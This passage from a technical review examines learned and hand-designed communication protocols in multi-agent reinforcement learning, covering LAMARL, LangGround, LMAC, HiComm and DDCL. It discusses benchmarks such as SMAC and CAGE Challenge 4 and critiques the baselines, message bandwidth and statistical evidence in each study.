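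A hand-written protocol would still save time here. Agent 1 could search the top half of the 10×10 grid while agent 2 searched the bottom half, and each could then send the cells where it had seen goals. Sending two cells takes 13.3 bits. Both agents would know both positions after 28 steps and finish within 42, compared with 51 for the silent rule. A success rate with a limit of 200 steps can't measure this benefit, because agents following the silent rule already succeed every time.

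Hill and colleagues built one version that agents can't solve without messages, in which each agent sees only its teammate's goal. The free bit failed to train there too. They report no run with plan messages in this version, although that would have been the best test of their claim.

### A vocabulary of six words

Toquebiau and colleagues' method, LAMARL, comes much closer to a hand-written protocol. In their main task, four predators must find and catch two prey on an 18×18 grid. Each predator knows its own position and sees the 5×5 cells around it. The team loses one point per step, so faster captures score higher.

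The researchers wrote a program, called the oracle, that turns any observation into a short description such as "Prey North". The direction refers to a part of the map and can be a combination such as "North East". The vocabulary is six words: prey, north, south, east, west and center. In other tasks the descriptions also include colours, and the largest vocabulary has eleven words.

During training, each agent learns to act by reinforcement learning and to use the language from the oracle's examples. A captioning loss trains it to produce the oracle's description of what it sees:

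$$L = -\sum_k \log \hat p(t_k \mid o, t_0, \ldots, t_{k-1}),$$

where $o$ is the observation, $t_k$ is the $k$-th word of the oracle's description and $\hat p$ is the probability that the agent gives to that word. If an agent should send "Prey North" and gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.92. A second loss trains the agent to understand messages. It pulls the vector for a message towards the vector for the observations that the message describes, and pushes it away from the vectors for other observations. After training, the agents write their own messages without the oracle.

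Toquebiau and colleagues tested LAMARL on five tasks, with seven training runs per method. Besides the main task, these were:

- a foraging task on a grid, where four agents collect resources that need one, two or three agents to pick up
- a placement task, where two agents, each of which sees only the colour of its own cell, must find two landmarks of the same colour
- a predator-prey task with continuous movement, where two agents chase one prey
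- a version of the speaker-listener task in which both agents move and each knows only its partner's goal

Only the last of these is impossible without messages. In the other four, messages speed up the search.

LAMARL had the best final performance in all five tasks and learned fastest in three. Agents without messages did worst overall. Toquebiau and colleagues also compared LAMARL with three kinds of agent that send continuous vectors. Of these, agents sending plain vectors trained only by reward came close to LAMARL in the placement task, where LAMARL learned slowly at first.

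LAMARL agents sent 1.19 words per message on average, while the other agents sent two or four real numbers. Those 1.19 words carry about 3.1 bits with a six-word vocabulary and about 4.1 with an eleven-word one, while the vectors nominally carry 64 or 128 bits. Part of this difference probably arises because agents often had nothing to report. A 5×5 view covers 25 of the 324 cells in the main task, or about 8%, so most of the time a predator sees no prey, but its vector stays the same length. Nobody tried to shorten the vectors by rounding them or by letting agents stay silent. Rounding barely reduced performance in the referential games, so the difference in bits required may be much smaller.

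### How strong the vector baselines were

The three continuous baselines share LAMARL's general architecture but lack its language modules. One sends a vector of two numbers that the agents learn to use from reward alone. The other two also use grounding, an additional training objective that ties each message to something outside the reward.

The autoencoder baseline follows Lin, Huh and colleagues' *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021). An autoencoder compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. Lin and colleagues trained each agent to reconstruct its own view from the message it sent, so the message had to contain information about the world even before any other agent used it. Their agents trained separately, without gradients from their teammates, and such agents often never start using the channel. The original method is discrete because it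 quantises the messages, using a straight-through estimator for the gradient, but Toquebiau and colleagues' version sends two real numbers.

Two numbers are very few for encoding an observation, which in the main task consists of the agent's position and the red, green and blue values of 25 cells, or 77 numbers in all. Most cells are empty, which makes compression easier, but the coordinates of the two prey alone take four numbers. An autoencoder compressing all this into two numbers is not trained to favour the prey over anything else in the observation, whereas the oracle's messages contain only what the designer considers useful.

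The language-grounded baseline follows LangGround, which Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*. They first let agents built on large language models play the task and recorded what those agents wrote in each situation. They then trained reinforcement-learning agents whose message vectors had to resemble the vector that a text model assigns to the recorded sentence. The additional loss is

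$$1 - \cos(c, h),$$

where $c$ is the agent's message, $h$ is the vector for the sentence, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The messages remain continuous, but to read one, a person can look up the recorded sentence whose vector is closest.

LangGround's messages originally had 256 numbers, but Toquebiau and colleagues' version has four. This might matter a lot, since vectors of four numbers did poorly in the walking-robot experiment. Toquebiau and colleagues chose small vectors partly to keep the bandwidth low, which is a legitimate aim, but it means the experiment compares words only with very small vectors and doesn't show that words beat vectors in general.

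The two studies also rank the baselines differently. Toquebiau and colleagues found that LangGround did best among the vector methods in most tasks, although in the placement task it was no better than agents without messages. Li and colleagues found that LangGround and the autoencoder were about equal in two predator-prey tasks, and that LangGround was ahead in a search-and-rescue task, where agents need to share requests and intentions as well as observations. They used the same architecture for all methods and three random seeds per method. Two of their other baselines learn discrete tokens with positions in a continuous space, as in the work of Tucker and colleagues. Both trailed LangGround in all three tasks and the autoencoder in the predator-prey tasks. This is slight evidence against learned discrete codes, at least when the aim is to finish quickly.

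### Words as messages and words as lessons

LAMARL differs from the vector baselines in at least three ways. Its messages are discrete, their meanings are designed, and its agents get extra training from the oracle's descriptions. Toquebiau and colleagues separated some of these effects by testing variants of LAMARL in the main task, again with seven runs each. Depending on the variant, agents received "perfect" messages straight from the oracle, sent their raw observations, or sent no messages. The variants also differed in whether they included the language losses.

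| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own words against the oracle's words, both with language training | Who writes the message | About equal |
| Language training against none, both without messages | Training signal | Language training better |
| Language training against none, both with the oracle's words | Training signal | Language training better |
| Oracle's words against no messages, both with language training | Message | Oracle's words better |
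| Oracle's words against raw observations, both without language training | Message | Oracle's words better |

In the first row, replacing the agents' messages with correct ones didn't help, which indicates that the agents had mastered the vocabulary. The next two rows are the most surprising, because agents that had learned to describe what they saw did better even when no other agent received the descriptions. So some of LAMARL's lead over the vector baselines doesn't come from messages. The captioning loss teaches the network that the positions of prey matter, which agents trained without it have to learn from reward alone.

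It isn't clear that this requires language. The oracle's descriptions label the important features of each observation. A network that learned to predict the prey's coordinates as two numbers might benefit just as much, but the experiment doesn't test one. Li and colleagues suggest something similar about LangGround. Their recorded messages come from agents that play the task well, so the training signal steers the policy as well as the messages.

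The last row is the cleanest comparison of messages in either study. Neither variant has language training, so the difference comes from the content and form of the messages. The oracle's words are also a true hand-written protocol, and they led to better performance than the raw observations despite containing less information. With raw observations, each agent receives 77 numbers from each of the four team members, or 308 in total, and most of them describe empty cells. With the oracle's words, it receives at most a few words about where the prey are. Toquebiau and colleagues attribute the result to compression, which makes the exchanged information easier to learn from. Short messages have also beaten the full-information reference in other studies.

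The oracle's messages are "perfect" only in that they follow the rules of its protocol, which isn't necessarily the best hand-written one. Its five direction words and their combinations divide the map into about nine regions, which takes 3.2 bits. Naming the prey's exact cell would take log₂ 324 ≈ 8.3 bits, still a very short message, and would presumably let the other predators go straight there.

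The variants don't include a comparison of words and vectors with the same additional training. That test would give an agent the captioning loss but have it send a learned vector or symbol. If the agent matched LAMARL, the entire benefit would come from the training signal. Agents trained to imitate LangGround's sentence vectors come fairly close to this test, but their additional loss acts on a message of four numbers, while LAMARL's decoder produces words from a vector of 16 numbers. In the later paper *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, agents learn short discrete symbols with an autoencoder, and a training objective then aligns these symbols with descriptions from a language model.

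Toquebiau and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal vectors to support their case. They labelled each observation with the oracle's description and measured how neatly observations with the same label cluster together, on a scale where 1 is best. LAMARL scored 0.59 and LangGround 0.06. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because LAMARL trained on exactly these labels. The arrangement of the clusters is more interesting, because "North East" lay between "North" and "East" in every run, although nothing in the vocabulary indicates that the two directions are neighbours.

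### Teams from different training runs

Toquebiau and colleagues also tested all the methods with unfamiliar partners by mixing agents from separate training runs of the same method in the main task. The four-agent teams ranged from all four agents coming from one run to each coming from a different run, and each kind of team played 25,000 episodes.

Teams that sent no messages lost only a little when the researchers mixed them, which gives a rough idea of how much mixing hurts when agents move differently but have no messages to misunderstand. Teams that sent vectors lost clearly more as the mix became more varied. LAMARL teams also lost some performance, but they had the highest success rate in every combination. Since their words mean the same thing in every run, most of their loss probably comes from differences in movement. The experiment is good evidence that a shared dictionary transfers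 between runs, but it doesn't show whether discrete messages transfer better than continuous ones, because no team used a learned discrete code.

When agents from different runs were teamed together, LangGround teams lost about as much performance as teams whose vectors had no grounding. This result is harder to explain, because a single pretrained text model should give the same target vector for "Prey North" in every run, so the agents should understand each other. One possible reason is that the four-number messages never got close enough to their targets, which would fit the low clustering score.

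Li and colleagues tested LangGround with even less familiar partners. They teamed two trained agents with one agent built on a large language model, which reads and writes English. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps needed to finish the task over 24 episodes. Fewer steps are better.

| Trained agents | Predator-prey, view of one cell | Predator-prey, own cell only | Search and rescue |
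|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| Autoencoder | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| No messages | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

LangGround did better than the autoencoder in both predator-prey tasks and worse in search and rescue. With 24 episodes, none of the differences is larger than about one and a half standard errors, so the table doesn't show which method is better. It does show a benefit over silent agents in the two harder tasks. The autoencoder's result in search and rescue is odd, because its vectors mean nothing to a partner that reads English, and Li and colleagues regard them as random messages in this test. The trained agents may have done well mainly because they had learned to move well.

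Grounding messages in recorded sentences also requires many recordings. In a predator-prey task on a 10×10 grid, Li and colleagues supplied reference sentences for only some of the situations and checked the agents' messages in the others. The average cosine similarity between the agents' messages and suitable sentences was 0.67 with references for 75% of situations, 0.30 with 50%, and 0.19 with 25%. Team performance also fell. The oracle in LAMARL avoids this problem because a program can describe any observation, but someone has to write that program for every new task and decide what it should mention.

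A person can communicate with LAMARL agents by typing words from their vocabulary. Toquebiau and colleagues put trained predators on an empty map, inserted messages such as "Prey North" by hand, and measured how the probability of each move changed compared with no message. The agents mostly became more likely to move in the named direction. The effect of "Prey West" was less clear because these agents already tended to go left without a message.

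## StarCraft, football and a simulated network: written protocols and learned vectors

Deciding what StarCraft units should tell each other is much harder than designing messages for a small grid world, where six words can be enough, because one unit's observation can contain more than 80 numbers. Two studies from 2026 avoid writing the whole protocol by hand. In LMAC, a language model writes it as a short computer program. In HiComm, agents learn what to ask their teammates for, and the answer is always an unaltered piece of a teammate's observation. Both methods beat most of the methods that use learned vectors in their comparisons. How strongly these results support the two methods depends on whether the agents in each task had useful information to share.

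### Battles that agents could win from memory

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is probably the most popular benchmark for cooperative agents. Its 14 maps are small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a fixed distance, and the team fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. Researchers usually report the percentage of battles the team wins.

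By 2022, the best algorithms won almost every battle on most maps in the StarCraft benchmark without sending messages. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that knew only their own number and the current time step, and couldn't see any units. On several maps, these agents won as often as agents with normal observations. At least one of the two algorithms tested learned a good policy this way on all but four maps.

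This was possible because every battle on a SMAC map starts with the same units in the same places, and chance plays little part afterwards. A sequence of moves that wins once will usually win again. Agents that replay such a sequence don't need messages because they have nothing new to tell each other.

Ellis and colleagues therefore built SMACv2, which randomizes unit types and starting positions in each battle and gives each unit type its own sight and attack ranges. Agents that saw only the time step did not learn a good policy on any of the new maps.

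SMACv2 forces agents to use their observations but gives them little need to communicate. Ellis and colleagues point out that units can see further than they can shoot and that the two armies start close together, so a unit can walk up to any enemy it sees and attack. They therefore designed a harder variant. The first agent to spot an enemy can keep seeing it, but in the strictest setting its teammates never can, even at close range. Agents struggled to win even a modest share of these battles, whereas they nearly solved some of the maps when every agent could see all enemies in range. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but neither LMAC nor HiComm has been run on this variant.

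Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, give another reason to doubt that the redesign changed much. They trained agents in SMAX, a simulator with imitations of SMAC and SMACv2 maps, and estimated whether one agent's history and current observation help predict a teammate's action when the teammate's own history and observation are already known. They found that this information helped on six of nine SMAC maps and two of three SMACv2 maps, 67% of each.

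This is weak evidence because the newer group has only three maps. The measure is also hard to interpret. An agent without messages acts only on its own history and observation, so a teammate's information can't add anything once the estimate fully accounts for these. Any remaining link would have to come from approximations in the estimate. The measure does seem to respond to design changes, since it flagged 20% of layouts in a cooking game that hides nothing and 82% in a later version that hides information from teammates.

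### Maps and drills for messages

Other researchers have built StarCraft maps on which one unit knows something that the others need, or on which units have to act at the same moment. This collection is known as SMAC-Comm. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested LMAC on four such maps:

- One Overseer, a flying scout, appears next to an enemy Roach at a random spot. Ten Banelings, which attack by exploding, start elsewhere and have to find the Roach.
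- Two Overseers guide twenty Banelings to two Roaches. Bae and colleagues added this map themselves.
- Three Banelings have to explode together to kill a Hydralisk, because a Medivac heals it if they arrive one by one.
- Five Zealots fight one Ultralisk, a single strong enemy that they can beat only with good positioning.

Google Research Football is a simulation in which each agent controls one player. Researchers often use its short attacking drills, such as three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. Ellis and colleagues note that the simulator assumes agents can see the full state, so messages matter only if researchers restrict what the players see. Zhao and colleagues hid everything outside a certain radius. In the two drills that Bae and colleagues used, each player's observation contains as many numbers as the full state (26 in one drill and 22 in the other), which suggests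 that the players had little to communicate.

### A language model writes the protocol

LMAC starts with a prompt that describes the task's goal and explains each number in the state and in an agent's observation. The language model, GPT-4.1 in most experiments, then writes a Python function that takes all the agents' observations and returns the message each agent receives. The function has no trainable parts, so this is a hand-written protocol, although its messages can contain real numbers.

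To find out what the protocol leaves out, Bae and colleagues train a decoder, a separate network that tries to reconstruct the full state from one agent's history and the messages it received. The decoder learns from 5,000 recorded episodes. For agent $i$ and each number $s_d$ in the state, an estimate $\hat s^{\,i}_d$ counts as correct if

$$(\hat s^{\,i}_d - s_d)^2 \le \alpha .$$

The language model then receives its own code along with the share of correct estimates for each agent and number, with and without messages. In the first revision, it adds information about the parts of the state that agents reconstruct badly. In the second, it looks for parts where accuracy varies widely across agents, because some can reconstruct them and others can't.

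On most of the StarCraft maps, α is 0.05. If coordinates run from 0 to 1, an estimate can be off by 0.22, more than a fifth of the width of the map, and still pass. Stricter thresholds gave worse protocols. Bae and colleagues suggest that a very strict threshold makes almost everything look unrecoverable, so the language model sends too much.

On the map with one Overseer, a Baneling's observation includes the positions of nearby things relative to itself but not its own position on the map.

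| Version | What the messages contain | What the decoder's errors revealed | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The Roach's position relative to the Overseer | Banelings can't tell where the Overseer is | 68.5% |
| Second | Also the Overseer's relative position and recent history | Some Banelings can't tell which teammates they are seeing | 77.8% |
| Third | Also a fixed reference point centred on the Overseer, and the identities of visible teammates | | 82.9% |

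Suppose the Overseer is at (20, 30) and the Roach is at (23, 28). The first protocol sends (3, −2), which is useless to a Baneling that doesn't know where the Overseer is. A Baneling at (5, 10) that knows its own position and the Overseer's can work out that the Roach is 18 steps to the right and 18 up.

The win rates in the table are averages over SMAC-Comm maps. On the map with one Overseer, the final protocol won 96.2% of battles.

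In the first draft of the code, each Baneling received 14 numbers. Two gave the Roach's relative position, one indicated whether the Overseer could see it, and eleven identified the sender. Those eleven carried no information because only the Overseer sends messages, so they never changed. Anyone reading the code can notice this in a minute, but finding the same redundancy in a learned vector would take an experiment.

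The protocol for the three Banelings changed in a similar way. These units must reach the same spot at the same time, but a long corridor looks much the same from every point. The first version shared the Hydralisk's relative position and each unit's health. The second added the directions in which each Baneling could move, which can help reveal its position because walls block some of them. The third added a summary of each unit's last ten moves and the relative positions of visible teammates.

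One run of this method used about 70,000 tokens and cost 23 cents, and the agents don't call the language model while they play. The choice of language model made little difference, with average win rates between 79.8% and 82.9% for five models. The protocol for the three Banelings also worked almost as well after moderate changes to the map. Its win rate was 75.2% originally, 73.4% with the starting positions switched, and 74.2% with the units' sight range reduced.

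### The message and the training around it

LMAC agents don't use the messages directly. An encoder combines an agent's history with its messages into 20 numbers, and the agent acts on these. Three additional objectives train the encoder, and they have access to the full state during training:

- Reconstruction: another network must be able to rebuild the state from the 20 numbers.
- Reliability: the same network must predict which of its estimates are accurate.
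- Consistency: encoding the rebuilt state again must give the same 20 numbers, which discourages the encoder from keeping anything irrelevant.

Removing the consistency objective lowered the average win rate on SMAC-Comm from 82.9% to 66.5%, and removing the reliability objective lowered it to 76.6%. The 16.4-point drop without the consistency objective was slightly larger than the 14.4-point gain from both revisions of the protocol combined.

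A test in the LMAC paper's appendix suggests that training does not account for most of the method's success. Bae and colleagues kept LMAC's training but replaced the language model's messages with those of two learned methods, TarMAC and SMS. TarMAC sends vectors that receivers weight by attention. In SMS, agents request only the messages that a network predicts will be valuable. The table gives win rates in percent.

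| Messages | Training | One Overseer | Three Banelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's | LMAC | 96.2 | 75.2 |
| SMS | LMAC | 59.0 | 23.5 |
| SMS | Original | 56.1 | 21.5 |
| TarMAC | LMAC | 25.2 | 16.6 |
| TarMAC | Original | 22.5 | 12.1 |

LMAC's training improved the learned methods by only 2 to 4.5 points. Replacing the SMS messages with the written ones then added 37 points on one map and 52 on the other. On these maps, at least, most of the lead comes from what the written messages contain.

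The two results are compatible if the extra objectives help agents use information already in the messages but can't make up for missing information. The swap test covers only two maps, though, both designed to require messages. It also lacks a run that keeps LMAC's training but removes the messages, which would show how much the training contributes on its own.

### Three points of headroom on SMACv2

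That missing run matters most on SMACv2. Bae and colleagues compared LMAC there with two versions of QMIX, the algorithm it builds on. QMIX without messages is the lower baseline, and QMIX with agents that see the whole state is the full-information reference. The table shows the percentage of battles won after 3 million training steps, averaged over five seeds. Each column is one of the three StarCraft races, with five units on each side.

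| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 61.69 | 48.44 | 34.79 |
| QMIX with the full state | 64.77 | 56.40 | 40.06 |
| LMAC | 67.87 | 57.96 | 42.18 |
| MAIC | 63.80 | 51.93 | 38.59 |
| T2MAC | 61.67 | 48.16 | 35.09 |
| NDQ | 59.20 | 48.03 | 38.75 |
| MASIA | 54.72 | 32.43 | 34.22 |
| SMS | 34.00 | 27.00 | 13.53 |
| TarMAC | 29.68 | 22.56 | 15.47 |
| All observations shared | 18.44 | 16.93 | 6.83 |

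On the Terran map, the headroom is 64.77 − 61.69 = 3.08 points. The standard deviation across seeds is 5.4 points for the floor and 2.8 for the reference, so the headroom is only about 1.1 times its standard error. Five seeds are too few to show that knowing the full state helps on this map, let alone to rank ways of communicating parts of it. The headroom is larger on the Protoss map (7.96 points) and the Zerg map (5.27 points).

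Five of the six learned methods score below the floor on the Terran map, although T2MAC misses it by only 0.02 points. The exception is MAIC, which tailors messages to each teammate. Agents that share all their observations do far worse, at 18.44%. They have about as much information as agents with the full state, so they must have trouble learning to use it. On these maps an observation has about 80 to 90 numbers, so five observations make an input of more than 400 numbers, while the state has 120 to 130.

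Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *M2I2*, suggest that feeding every agent's observations straight into the policy network makes the policy harder to learn. Their agents did best when they shared 60% of the numbers they observed, rather than 40% or 80%. Tight limits on message size can also make learned methods perform worse than QMIX without messages. This happened to most of CACOM's rivals on some SMAC maps when Li and Zhang (2023), who introduced CACOM in *Context-aware Communication for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, allowed each message two bits for every action available to a unit.

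LMAC beats both the floor and the reference on all three maps. On the Terran map, it leads the floor by 6.18 points, about twice the reference's lead of 3.08. Bae and colleagues argue that the written protocol is more useful than the raw state because it selects the relevant facts. This could be right, but the reference agents don't have LMAC's encoder or its training objectives. In the swap test, these raised the scores of learned methods by up to 4.5 points, so a similar effect could account for most of LMAC's lead over the floor on the Terran map. This comparison is rough because the swap test used different maps. Two more runs would settle the question, one with LMAC's training and no messages, and one with LMAC's training and the full state as the message.

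In football, LMAC also beat the agents with the full state. Bae and colleagues attribute this to football's high-dimensional observations, which they say slow down learning. But the football states have 26 and 22 numbers, fewer than on any of their StarCraft maps. States this small leave little information to hide from the agents or to compress, so better training seems a more natural explanation than better messages.

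The comparison also slightly favours LMAC, because Bae and colleagues report it with the best value of α but leave the other methods at their default settings. The runs are also short, at 3 million steps. Ellis and colleagues trained for 10 million, as did Zhao and colleagues, whose QMIX agents show a wider gap between the floor and full information. The size of this gap therefore depends on how long the agents train as well as on the maps.

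### Asking a teammate about one computer

Zhao and colleagues tested HiComm mainly on CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated computer network built for training defenders. They instead trained six attackers, against defenders that no longer learn. The network has nine subnets with up to 16 computers each. Each attacker keeps a table with five entries per computer, such as how much access the attackers have to it and whether it is reachable. An attacker learns about computers only as it reaches them, and it keeps that knowledge for the rest of the episode.

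At each step, an attacker can get one row of a teammate's table. In this task, the groups in HiComm's protocol are subnets and the objects are computers. The attacker first summarises in a query vector what it knows and which computers it knows nothing about. It then picks a subnet, then a teammate, and the teammate uses the query to pick a computer and return its row.

The three choices select one of 9 × 5 × 16 = 720 rows, or about 9.5 bits. Splitting the decision lets the networks use 9 + 5 + 16 = 30 outputs instead of 720. Training uses the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax, plus an extra objective that favours rows where the teammate has more information than the attacker that is asking. For example, it favours the row for a computer if the attacker has recorded access level 0 and the teammate has recorded 2.

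The table sets the MAPPO rewards beside the traffic, in kilobytes per receiving agent and episode.

| Method | Reward | Kilobytes | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 990 | 0 | 0% |
| T2MAC | 1,554 | 134.2 | 50% |
| CACOM | 1,692 | 36.8 | 63% |
| HiComm | 1,941 | 7.7 | 85% |
| All observations shared | 2,110 | 8,420.6 | 100% |

HiComm's 1,941 closes about 85% of the gap between 990 and 2,110, with about a fifth of CACOM's traffic and less than a thousandth of full sharing's. With IPPO, T2MAC outperformed HiComm but used 143.8 kilobytes to HiComm's 8.4.

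The figure of 7.7 kilobytes per episode probably leaves something out. An episode has 500 steps, so the figure works out to about 15 bytes per step. Five single-precision numbers take 20 bytes, even without the query and the address. Some attackers are inactive early in an episode, which may explain the shortfall, but it isn't clear whether the count includes the query vector. However, the five entries seem to be small whole numbers and yes-or-no flags, so a compact encoding would need far less than 20 bytes.

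The reward also overstates how much the messages helped with the attackers' final objective. To complete an attack, they have to discover a subnet, scan a computer, break in, gain full control and then disrupt the service it runs. They also earn reward when ordinary users can't do their work or reach a service. Over 100 test episodes with MAPPO, attackers without messages completed 232 disruptions, HiComm attackers 246, and attackers with full information 497, so HiComm closed only 14/265 ≈ 5% of the gap. HiComm attackers also made more than twice as many attempts as those without messages. Zhao and colleagues present the count as a check that HiComm doesn't earn its reward by neglecting the attack, and it passes. But the 85% measures a gain in general disruption rather than in completed attacks.

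### Unaltered facts against encoded ones

One experiment in the HiComm study isolates a small but important difference between designed and learned messages. Zhao and colleagues kept all the choices the same but passed the selected row through a small network before it reached the receiver. The network takes five numbers, computes eight intermediate values and returns five numbers.

| Payload | Reward with MAPPO | Reward with IPPO |
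|---|---|---|
| The row itself | 1,941 | 1,527 |
| The row after a small network | 1,544 | 844 |
| A learned summary of the sender's whole table | 1,109 | 961 |
| No messages | 990 | 1,436 |

With MAPPO, the small network reduces the share of the gap closed from 85% to 49%. With IPPO, agents using the network do much worse than agents without messages. The network is large enough to copy the row unchanged, because each of five intermediate values could pass on one entry. The learned payload could therefore have been as good as the designed one, so the loss must come from training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that any encoder harms the protocol, which is somewhat too broad a conclusion from two encoders and one task.

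The format of the question also affected reward. When a single choice among 144 computers replaced the separate choices of subnet and computer, reward fell to 1,381 with IPPO and to 690 with MAPPO, well below the floor. Changes this large suggest that the unreported variation between training runs could also be large.

Neither study includes a freely learned discrete language. HiComm's choices are discrete, but the designers fixed their meaning, so picking subnet 3 always means asking about subnet 3. The CACOM baseline is the closest to a learned discrete language. It rounds each number in its vectors to one of a few evenly spaced levels and learns the spacing. In the StarCraft and football runs, it uses two bits per number, which gives four levels. As with the quantised messages in referential games, the set of possible messages is finite, but gradient training still handles them as vectors.

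The Overseer map would be a good place to try a learned discrete code. It is a larger version of the speaker-listener task, in which one agent knows the target and ten need to reach it. Two symbols from an alphabet of 32 can carry 10 bits, enough to name one cell on a 32×32 grid. Learning such a code from reward could still be difficult, because all ten Banelings would have to interpret the symbols while working out their own positions. Even with TarMAC's continuous vectors, the team won only 22.5% of its battles on this map.

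## Channels where every bit counts: message precision and radio access

In most of the experiments so far, researchers let agents communicate without a bit limit and counted the bits afterwards. Messages on a real network have to be encoded in bits, and the network's capacity may be small. Ten robots that each broadcast 16 single-precision numbers ten times a second need 51,200 bits per second. One radio experiment from 2026 includes results at 250 bits per second, which is too slow to send even eight of those numbers each second without rounding.

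Discrete messages are most likely to have an advantage on channels where every bit counts. Agents cannot realistically send unrounded vectors over these channels after training, so the question is whether the bits should be chosen by a network trained with gradients, a network trained from reward alone, or an engineer.

### Noise that both sides know

Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, found a way to send bits and still train by backpropagation. Later papers call the method Differentiable Discrete Communication Learning, or DDCL. The sender computes a real number $z$. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a step size $\delta$ and on the seed of a random number generator, and then do the following:

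1. Both draw the same random number $\varepsilon$ between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$.
2. The sender adds $\varepsilon$ to $z$, rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of $\delta$, and sends the whole number $m$ that identifies this multiple.
3. The receiver computes $\hat z = m\delta - \varepsilon$.

With $\delta$ = 0.1, $z$ = 0.27 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.04, $z + \varepsilon$ is 0.31, so the sender transmits 3 and the receiver gets 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. With $\varepsilon$ = −0.03, the sender transmits 2 and the receiver gets 0.23.

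Freed and colleagues prove that $\hat z = z + e$, where the error $e$ is uniform between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$ and independent of $z$. Ordinary rounding turns both 0.27 and 0.28 into 0.3, so that change in $z$ has no effect. With the shared noise, raising $z$ by 0.01 raises the average of $\hat z$ by exactly 0.01. Training can therefore use a derivative of 1, as the straight-through estimator does, but here the gradient is correct on average instead of biased. The noise takes up no channel capacity because the receiver subtracts it.

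The proof fails if the link corrupts messages in a way that depends on their content. Freed and colleagues solve this by having both sides apply the same random renumbering to the possible messages before each transmission, so an error is equally likely to turn a message into any other. This keeps the gradient correct but makes the errors larger. A flip in the last bit of a four-bit number would normally change 6 to 7, which may hardly matter, but with renumbering it can change 6 to any other number.

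One test of DDCL used a 10×10 grid where each of two agents knows its own position and the other's goal. Naming the goal takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and the agents could send 40 bits per step. DDCL learned nearly as fast as agents sending real numbers, and much faster than agents that learned which bits to send from reward alone. When the link flipped 10% of zeros and 5% of ones, DDCL learned more slowly and ended up worse, but the agents learning from reward alone failed completely.

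Agents performed about as well with messages of ten four-level elements as with real-valued messages, and only slightly worse with five binary elements. Five bits can narrow the goal's location from 100 cells to a block of about three, and an agent can probably find the goal by wandering within that block.

DDCL did less well on a second task, in which two agents searched for goals visible only from adjacent cells. It beat agents without messages, but stopped improving at a level that agents sending real numbers exceeded. With bit flips, neither DDCL nor learning from reward made much progress.

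Neither task includes a hand-designed protocol for comparison. In the first task, a designer could send the goal's seven-bit number five times, using 35 of the 40 bits, and have the receiver take a majority vote on each bit. At the same flip rates, the goal would arrive intact about 96% of the time, and a new message would follow at the next step. The experiment shows that DDCL is a good way to learn bits, but it doesn't show that learned bits are better than hand-designed ones.

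### A price for precision

Agents with a 40-bit budget have no reason to use fewer bits. *Discrete Communication Learning via Backpropagation on Bandwidth-Limited Communication Networks* (Freed, 2020) therefore gives messages different lengths and penalizes longer ones during training. The first message is the empty string, the next two are "0" and "1", the next four have two bits, and so on.

*Learning what to say and how precisely*, which Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues published in 2025, extends the method from numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers of any size and sign. The price of sending one number is

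$$\log_2\left(\frac{2|z|}{\delta} + 1\right),$$

which is an upper limit on the average length of the message in bits. With $\delta$ = 0.1, sending 0 is free, 0.27 costs 2.7 bits and 3 costs 5.9 bits. The step size stays the same, so a sender that needs to distinguish more cases has to spread them over a wider range, which makes the numbers larger and the messages longer. A weight λ sets how much the price counts against the reward.

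The reported bit counts are slightly too low because they leave out the bits that mark where each message ends. Without those bits, "01" in Freed's code could be one message or a "0" followed by a "1". Freed argues correctly that a constant overhead doesn't change which messages are best, but it does raise the totals.

Kapoor and colleagues test the effect of penalizing message bits in an 8×8 grid, where a speaker sees the goal and a listener walks to it. The six possible goals have probabilities from 51.5% down to 0.3%. The agents succeeded every time. The speaker used 0.25 bits for the most common goal and 16 for the rarest, so it had learned the basic principle of data compression, shorter messages for more common goals, without being told the probabilities.

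| Code for the goal | Average bits |
|---|---|
| Fixed length, any of 64 cells | 6 |
| Learned | 4.75 |
| Fixed length, one of the six goals | 3 |
| Huffman code for the six goals | 1.84 |
| Theoretical minimum (entropy) | 1.81 |

Kapoor and colleagues compare the learned code with the 6-bit code and with the minimum. A designer who knew the six goals could number them using 3 bits. A standard Huffman code, which gives common items shorter codewords, would come within 0.03 bits of the minimum. The learned code is worse than either, partly because the rarest goal came up in only 52 training episodes.

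Raising λ reduced the bits per episode from about 110 to 90 without lowering the success rate. At the highest λ, the speaker sent only a few bits and success fell to 55%. A listener that ignores the speaker and always walks to the most common goal would succeed 51.5% of the time, so these messages were almost useless.

### Success against bits

Kapoor and colleagues then added DDCL to four existing methods that send vectors, and to a plain transformer trained with MAPPO. They left out StarCraft because agents can often win there without messages. The table compares the networks using DDCL with the same networks sending 32-bit numbers, in a traffic junction with 20 cars and a pursuit task with 10 predators. Changes in success are relative, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds.

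| Network | Junction: success | Junction: bits | Pursuit: success | Pursuit: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | +1% (−10 to +12) | 19 times fewer | +14% (−8 to +48) | 10 times fewer |
| GA-Comm | −10% (−18 to 0) | 10 times fewer | −1% (−19 to +27) | 13 times fewer |
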